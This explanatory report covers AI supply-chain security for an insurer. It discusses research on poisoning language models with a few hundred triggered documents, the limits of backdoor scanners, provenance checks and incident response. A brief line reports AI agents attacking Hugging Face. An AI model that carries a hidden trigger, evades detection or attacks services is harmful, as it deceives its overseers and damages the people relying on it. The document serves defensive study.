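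These numbers measure exposure to models with warnings, and a warning doesn't mean anyone attacked the model. The most reused flagged model, Ultralytics' YOLO11, accounts for 100 of the 419 descendants. Qin and colleagues examined a file from this model and judged the file harmless because it used the suspicious function only to rebuild one of its own parts. So nearly a quarter of the apparent spread may come from a false alarm. But publishers don't have to declare a parent, so the true number of descendants is higher than 419. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a mention in code doesn't prove that a program ever loaded the model, and that the scanners don't look for poisoned training data.

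A buyer can trace a model's declared parents back to the original, look up the warnings for each, and ask the supplier for the hash of the file it started from. The buyer can then compare the model's weights with the parent's. If the supplier says it retrained only the last few layers, the earlier layers should match exactly. Some suppliers instead train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the original model. The buyer can then get the original from its maker and add the adapter itself. Neither method helps if the original model already had a backdoor.

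### The behaviour: 250 documents and a hidden trigger

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. The trigger can be a phrase, a symbol or, for an image model, a small mark in a picture. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

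Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

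The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to a buyer like the insurer. They took a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A contractor therefore can't rely on a large clean dataset to make a few poisoned batches harmless.

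The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers state. Their largest model is small by current standards, and the behaviours they planted were simple: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and obeying harmful requests. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly. They also placed the documents in the data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses. The results are good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial one.

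Ordinary tests rarely find a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Several specialized detection methods did well in 2026 under particular conditions.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner lets a model write freely, looks for strings that recur, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produced the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the trigger made a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models. It may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The clean sample is small, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean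 model in five would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The method fails if the model doesn't leak the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter that wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one of which was related to the backdoor. A scanner that looks for repetition can do little with a single text. The paper promotes a rival method, which compares the suspect model with a second one and picked out that text.

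Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In tests on small language models, the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every model with a backdoor. It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A correction removed these false alarms, but the gap between clean and backdoored models narrowed on other model families, and the threshold for one family was based on a single clean model. To use the method, a buyer needs several clean models fine-tuned in much the same way as the model being checked.

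*TokenScanner* (2026) caught 96.55% of poisoned adapters for image generators but wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If one adapter in 100 were poisoned, about 92% of the warnings would be false.

Unlike these methods, Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is designed for models that sort photographs. It searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for any picture it is added to, which can be a sign of a backdoor. Researchers have since built backdoors that it misses.

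### The data: records, checksums and samples

If detection in the finished model is unreliable, a buyer can try to check what went into the model. The usual records are each data batch's source, collection date and checksum (a hash used to detect changes). NCSC New Zealand points out that a matching checksum does not rule out tampering before publication, which is also true for software.

Reviewers can also check a random sample, which works much better on small datasets. Suppose the insurer's contractor used 20,000 photographs and 250 were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 50 were poisoned, the chance would fall to about 53%. The reviewer also has to recognise the photograph as odd, which is easy if it has a strange symbol in the corner and a wrong label, but not if the change is subtle.

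The training text for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study is equivalent to about 260 million documents of 1,000 words or word fragments each. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters can check all the text, but their designers have to know what to look for.

Web data can also change after somebody has checked it. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so whoever controls an address can swap the picture after the list is published. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that spending $60 on expired domain names would have let them alter 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier list, or 40,000 pictures. Checking each picture against a stored hash would catch the swap, but it would also reject many harmless pictures that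 a website had merely resized. It is safer to download once, keep a dated copy and train only from that. The copy takes up storage, and it can include poisoned or illegal material that was online on the day of the download.

Datasets can also contain code. The intrusion at Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. The joint guidance recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until somebody has tested it, and the intrusion is a good reason to do so even for a set of photographs.

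### Attesting the training itself

Some researchers want developers to sign a record at each step of training, much as a build service signs a provenance record for software. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that the record cover the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware and the hash of the resulting model. The buyer's gate would check these records and the file format, then admit the model, block it or hold it for human review. For instance, it would hold a model that has no signature and an unsafe format.

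This would make it much harder to swap a model or its paperwork unnoticed. But a signature only proves who made the claim, so a dishonest contractor can still sign a false record. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need other tests. They have published a plan for testing the gate but no results, so nobody knows yet how often it would delay harmless models.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues tested a way to check a claim about how a model was trained. The trainer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. A checker then reruns a few stretches of the training and accepts small differences from rounding. The method worked on small image classifiers, but other researchers later produced false records that passed the check. The checker also needs access to the data. Even an honest record would show only that the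 model came from that data, which could itself be poisoned.

### The insurer's image model

Suppose the contractor delivers its fine-tuned image model as a pickle file. The insurer's results might look like this:

| Check | What the insurer does | What it finds | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Scans the file, then converts it to safetensors on an isolated machine | One warning, about a function that rebuilds a layer | How the model behaves |
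| Origin | Compares the hash with one the contractor reads out by phone | The hashes match | Whether somebody altered the model before the contractor hashed it |
| Ancestry | Traces the model to its original on the hub and compares the layers | No warnings, and the layers that should match do | What the original maker trained it on |
| Behaviour | Runs 2,000 old claims photographs and Neural Cleanse | 94% correct, no pattern found | Whether there is a trigger that neither test would reveal |
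| Data | Reviews 300 of the contractor's 20,000 photographs | Six wrong labels, no strange marks | What is in the other 19,700 |

The insurer has good evidence that the file is safe to load and came from the contractor. It has much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, and more tests of the same kind would add little.

Fine-tuning a small image model on 20,000 photographs probably takes one GPU a few hours, so the insurer can ask the contractor for the training script and the photographs and run the job itself. It would need somebody who can read the script, but it would no longer have to trust the contractor's machines or account of the training. It would still have to trust the original model.

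For that part, the insurer has to limit how much a wrong answer can cost. A fraudster who knew the trigger would use it to make minor damage look severe, because the insurer pays more for severe damage. If handlers sort a random 2% of claims by hand, they have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of 20 fraudulent ones. They would do better to look at the photographs in every claim above, say, €5,000. A fraudster could still stay below that limit, but would have to make more claims to earn the same amount.

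## Sharing security information and responding to a compromise

Tests can miss a hidden trigger, and a patient attacker can outlast a waiting period, so the insurer will eventually run a compromised component. An outsider will probably notice first, and the damage will then depend on how fast the warning reaches the insurer and what its staff do in the next few hours.

### How a warning reaches the insurer's scanner

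Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the gateway library that lets outsiders read the keys it holds. She tells the volunteers privately so they can fix it before criminals learn of it. If nobody answers, she can ask a coordinator to help. One such coordinator, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, takes reports through the online platform VINCE.

A researcher who finds a vulnerability but expects a lawsuit may keep quiet, or publish without warning anyone. CISA and four other agencies wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) for organisations that receive vulnerability reports. According to CPO Magazine, the agencies recommend a "safe harbor" policy, which assures researchers acting in good faith that they won't face legal action under hacking laws. They also recommend that organisations specify beforehand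 what a report should contain and how long researchers should wait before publishing.

Once the maintainers confirm the flaw, an organisation authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a number, such as CVE-2026-12345, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. NIST's vulnerability database then adds a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST now does this for only some flaws, so a scanner that relies only on its data can miss others. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, blames the reduced coverage on cuts in staff and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

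Open-source advisories are more useful for packages. They usually follow a common format called OSV, which gives the registry, the package name and the affected versions. If an advisory lists versions of `example-gateway` on PyPI up to 2.4.1 as affected, a program can check it against the SBOM for the claims assistant that night.

Malicious releases have separate records in the same format, because they contain no flaw to fix. These records often appear after the registry has removed the release, so they help the insurer find machines that installed it but rarely prevent the installation. Companies that scan new packages give faster warnings, and the insurer's mirror can check their feeds every few minutes.

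AI models have increased the number of reported flaws. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. It collects flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and discloses them through VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's alert published by Mondaq. It doesn't handle attacks in progress. The White House (2026) promised that it would advance faster than the country's adversaries. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Two volunteers who receive 40 confirmed flaws in a week still can't fix them all, but they can start with the worst.

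### Flaws in models

Most flaws in models have no CVE record. A bug in the code that loads a model gets a CVE number like any other bug, but a backdoor in the model's weights usually doesn't, and neither does a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. CVE records work best when each version of a product stays the same and a repair is available. A phrase that overrides a model's instructions may work once in five attempts, on a hosted model that changes without notice, and the maker may have no repair except further training.

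Private databases fill part of the gap. By April 2025, Protect AI's database held four million scans covering 1.4 million model repositories, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Its warnings identify each model by its name on the hub. The insurer's image model is a fine-tuned copy with a different name, so the insurer also has to look up the models that the copy was derived from.

### The exchanges and what they do today

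Public records leave out much of what a defender wants to know early, such as an unconfirmed suspicion about a supplier. Companies exchange these details in smaller groups.

| Exchange | Who takes part | What it does today |
|---|---|---|
| Sector ISACs | Firms in one sector, such as finance, health or water | Pass warnings between members and from governments, and run exercises |
| The US government's AI-ISAC | AI companies and critical sectors, if it opens | Apparently nothing yet |
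| CISA's AI playbook | CISA's partners in industry and government | Explains how to share AI incidents and flaws, and what CISA does with them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Runs a private channel for its members |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Organisations that submit AI incidents | Circulates anonymised reports |

The natural choice for the insurer is FS-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for finance, which has members in many countries. An ISAC's work is often routine. For example, two days after the launch of Gold Eagle, WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) passed the news on to water companies. ISACs are also trying out AI. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, to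 see how AI could improve their defences.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with two other bodies, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, a CISA official said in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The center doesn't appear to have opened since. *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025) announces a private body with the same name, so a supplier that claims to belong to "the AI-ISAC" should explain which one it means.

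It is also unclear who would lead such work in Washington. A report in August urged the government to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). But the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of its AI task force, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with critical industries (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

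CISA's January 2025 playbook contains voluntary instructions, which CISA (2025) urged partners to build into their own response plans. An insurer outside the United States can base an internal form on the playbook's structure.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made its sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: threats, worrying capabilities, and flaws such as data poisoning. The Forum's director testified in June 2026 that the private channel was running (Meserole, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how often members use it, or whether the four laboratories that shared Irregular as a supplier discussed their incidents there. The insurer isn't a member, so it learns only what the Forum makes public.

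MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. In 2024 it added a way to submit incident reports, which it anonymises before sharing them with other contributors. This suits a company that wants to warn others without naming itself, but the recipients can't always ask the company questions.

### Marking confidential warnings

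Members of these groups usually mark a warning with the Traffic Light Protocol, which specifies how far the recipient may pass it on.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
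| TLP:CLEAR | Anybody |

The labels are a convention, not a law, so a member who breaks them risks losing the group's trust but usually doesn't risk legal action. They can also stop a warning from reaching someone who needs it. Suppose FS-ISAC sends the insurer a TLP:AMBER warning about the document connector. The insurer can tell its clients but not the connector's maker, a supplier and the only one able to repair it. The insurer should ask the sender for permission to tell the maker. A sender can avoid this delay by writing two versions, one with the technical details at TLP:GREEN and another with the victim's name at TLP:RED.

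### Why companies keep quiet

A company that admits to a break-in may hand evidence to customers who want to sue, or prompt a regulator to investigate. It may also lose business to rivals that had the same problem and said nothing. Other companies get some of the benefit of sharing, while the company that shares bears most of the risk. AI companies have been slow to disclose incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further cases, often weeks or months late, and some only after outside researchers had found them.

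Companies worry about competition law because sharing groups bring rivals together. If five insurers agree to drop the same labelling firm after a rumour, the firm could call it a boycott. Exchanging a hash or an attacker's address is much safer. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The insurer should therefore share facts about an attack and decide alone whether to keep the supplier.

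### The American law on sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and liability under competition law when they share signs of an attack with each other or with the government. It also protects them when they monitor their own networks, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. People often call the Act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

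The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions, but it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs through 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. The House's defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add definitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). A company that shares information after 11 December should check whether the protection still applies.

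Business groups say the uncertainty is dangerous and that Gold Eagle depends on the Act, but Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. His members had already decided to share, so he may see less of the problem than a company considering it for the first time. He also wants Congress to define newer threats in the Act, such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers.

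In July 2026 CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils for government and critical industries (Edwards, 2026, in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its charter also omits the liability protection that participants in the previous councils had. In November the White House task force discussed how companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no rule.

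The EU has no equivalent of the American Act, but DORA expressly allows financial firms to exchange threat information in trusted groups. The insurer must tell its supervisor when it joins one. Sharing personal data still requires a legal basis, so the insurer should remove customers' names from anything it shares.

### Duties to report in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents, including malicious code in a product, so a compromised release of a commercial agent framework would count. Both requirements apply to products already on the market.

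| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | The manufacturer, to the national response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours after learning of it; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround exists |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | The same | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the second |
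| DORA, major incident | The insurer, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours of that report; final report a month after the update |
| Data protection law | The insurer, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to harm anyone |

A manufacturer must also tell affected users, which helps the insurer because it will hear from the maker of its agent framework. But the Act doesn't cover the volunteers who maintain the gateway library or, in most cases, a hosted model.

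Dozens of security experts objected to the reporting duty in 2023, while the EU was still drafting the law. They argued that it would give governments a list of unrepaired flaws that spies or criminals could steal. Manufacturers report only flaws that attackers already use, which limits the added danger, and a national team may delay passing on a sensitive report. But a flaw known to one criminal group may be unknown to many others, who could learn of it from a stolen list. The experts were therefore right to want a short list that few people can read.

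### How well sharing works

Warning operators directly can get more of them to fix a flaw, even one that has been in the news for weeks. In 2014 Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, exposed the memory of servers. About three weeks after it was announced, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found operators who still had vulnerable machines and warned one group before the other. *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports that 39.5% of the first group patched, against 26.8% of those still waiting for the warning. Most of the first group had still not patched when the comparison ended.

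*Helping Hands* (Xander Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that collected malicious web domains during the pandemic. Existing security systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the group's list. They covered only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, so the group did add new information on its own subject, but those domains made up less than 4% of the list.

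Neither study measured money lost or how long attackers stayed inside a company. Comparing members of an ISAC with other firms wouldn't show whether membership helps, because firms that join probably take more care anyway. An ISAC could test its warnings by sending each one an hour later to half its members, but few members would agree to the delay. The evidence supports paying for a cheap membership and a few feeds, but doesn't show that either reduces losses.

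A warning also needs a reader who can act, and the October report to LiteLLM arrived before dawn in California.

### The first day at the insurer

Suppose attackers publish version 2.5.0 of the gateway library at 11:30 on a Wednesday. The insurer's mirror blocks it because of the waiting period, so the claims assistant stays on 2.4.1. But a developer has rented a cloud machine for an experiment, and at 11:50 that machine installs 2.5.0 directly from PyPI. The warning reaches the insurer at 12:20.

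| Time | Step | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| By 13:00 | Search | Checks SBOMs, the mirror's logs and network logs |
| By 13:15 | Isolate | Cuts the machine's connections and copies its disk |
| By 16:00 | Revoke | Cancels every credential the machine could reach, and any tokens issued since 11:50 |
| That evening | Rebuild | Deletes the machine and makes a new one from a clean image |
| Within 72 hours | Notify | Reports to authorities where the rules require it, and tells affected suppliers and customers |
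| For at least six months | Check for reuse | Watches bills, logins and leaked archives |

**Search.** Searching the SBOMs and the mirror turns up nothing, because the developer bypassed both. The cloud network logs show one machine connecting to the attackers' published address at 11:52. The insurer should also search by time, because a machine that installed 2.5.0 and then upgraded would look clean in a search by current version. The time window has to cover every place the release was available. In the October attack, PyPI removed LiteLLM's release at 13:23 UTC, but Docker images labelled `latest` served it until 14:20, according to Help Net Security. Rebuilding from that image at 14:00 would have installed the malware again.

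After the Agent Framework attack, StepSecurity advised isolating affected machines before running Python or pip again, Help Net Security reports. Even using pip to check which version of a package is installed can run malware hidden in a startup file. An administrator can instead attach a copy of the disk to a clean machine and read the file names there.

Isolating one machine may not be enough if the compromised component is an agent. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an agent can act through several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If attackers had reached the claims assistant, the insurer would need to disconnect the assistant's server and withdraw its access to the document connector and the inference provider. Participants also noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar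 conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. The insurer therefore has to save the assistant's logs and exact model version before changing anything.

Speed matters most when revoking credentials. After the October attack, Wiz saw thieves start testing stolen cloud keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims. On that schedule, the insurer would have until about 16:20. In two other cases that Wiz traced, thieves tested keys within 30 minutes, which for the insurer would be by the time the warning arrived. An administrator should therefore first revoke the credentials that can do the most harm.

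| Credential on the machine | What to do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the inference provider | Make a new key and cancel the old one at the provider | Charges the thief has already run up |
| GitHub token | Cancel it, then look for new keys, users and workflows | Code the thief changed |
| The machine's cloud identity | Cancel sessions issued before isolation and narrow its permissions | Accounts the thief created with it |
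| The developer's browser logins | End all sessions and change the passwords | Data the thief has already copied |

The cloud identity needs the most care because malware can request new tokens for it, and StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens already issued, which can work for hours. The administrator should create the new keys on a clean machine, because malware that is still running would steal them too.

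The insurer should delete and rebuild an infected machine, because upgrading to a clean version may leave files from the malicious one in place. The October malware also kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of more code to download. The file was empty when Socket's researchers looked, but the attackers could have filled it later. Rebuilding loses the developer an afternoon's work, so the insurer should keep experiments easy to recreate.

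**Notification.** The experimental machine could read a folder of 4,000 old claims, which still show people's homes. If the storage logs show that nobody opened the folder, the insurer probably has no breach of those data to report. If somebody did, the 72-hour period for notifying the data protection authority runs through Saturday, so somebody has to work at the weekend. The insurer also tells the inference provider, which can look for misuse of the key, and sends the attackers' address and the file hashes to its ISAC.

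The last step would be different for a compromised model. A model with a backdoor has no key to cancel, but the insurer may have paid claims because of the model's answers. The insurer would go back to the last version it trusts and check past decisions, starting with the largest payments.

### Braintrust and keys that a supplier holds

Attackers sometimes steal keys from a supplier's systems. Braintrust, a service for testing and monitoring AI systems, stores its customers' keys for model providers. It discovered on 4 May 2026 that attackers had got into one of its cloud accounts, and emailed customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. It had confirmed only one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious increases in use, but it asked all customers to replace their keys.

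Most of those replacements may have been unnecessary, but Braintrust couldn't know which. It warned customers early and told them what signs of the attack to look for. This compares well with Fireworks, which took longer to tell some customers.

Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke the old keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps on its settings page. The timestamps show that Braintrust holds a new key, but not that the model provider has stopped accepting the old one. A customer has to revoke the old key in its account with the provider, then try it once to make sure it is refused. The insurer should record in its inventory which suppliers hold which of its keys, so that it doesn't have to find them first.

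### Mercor and data that nobody can revoke

The March attack on LiteLLM also reached Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected and hired outside investigators. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan wrote that it was unclear how the group had obtained the data, and that reports of it containing customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed.

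Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI was investigating but had not stopped its projects. Pausing prevents further losses and gives the customer time to ask questions, but it does nothing about data already taken and leaves contractors without work. Continuing makes sense if the supplier can show that it has removed the attackers and the customer can send it less data.

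A customer can replace a stolen key in an hour, but it can't undo the leak of a training method to rivals or of a contractor's recorded interview. If the insurer's labelling firm had a similar breach, the insurer would need to know which photographs the firm still held. It could work this out from the delivery dates in its inventory and the deletion confirmations the firm should have sent. It could then write to 300 customers instead of 20,000, provided the firm had really deleted the other photographs.

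### Checking for reuse months later

Hudson Rock analysed the archive stolen in the March attack five months later, in August. According to Help Net Security, it found 2,488 corporate domains in the archive, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A company whose domain appears there has good reason to look for credentials that nobody replaced in March. The domain's presence doesn't prove that attackers entered the company's systems, because the data may have come from a contractor's laptop.

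Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, according to Martin. Stolen keys can still work after the arrests, and other criminals may have copies and use them. Wiz's researchers believe TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups.

The insurer can schedule checks for a week, a month and six months after the incident. Each time, an administrator tries the old credentials, looks through the cloud accounts for users nobody recognises, and compares the inference provider's bill with the number of letters processed. She can also ask a company that tracks stolen data whether the insurer's domain has appeared in any of it.

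Decoy keys make this easier. On each build machine, the insurer leaves a different key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. An alarm in October from the decoy on the experimental machine would show that somebody was still working through the stolen files, and the administrator would know which machine's credentials to check again.
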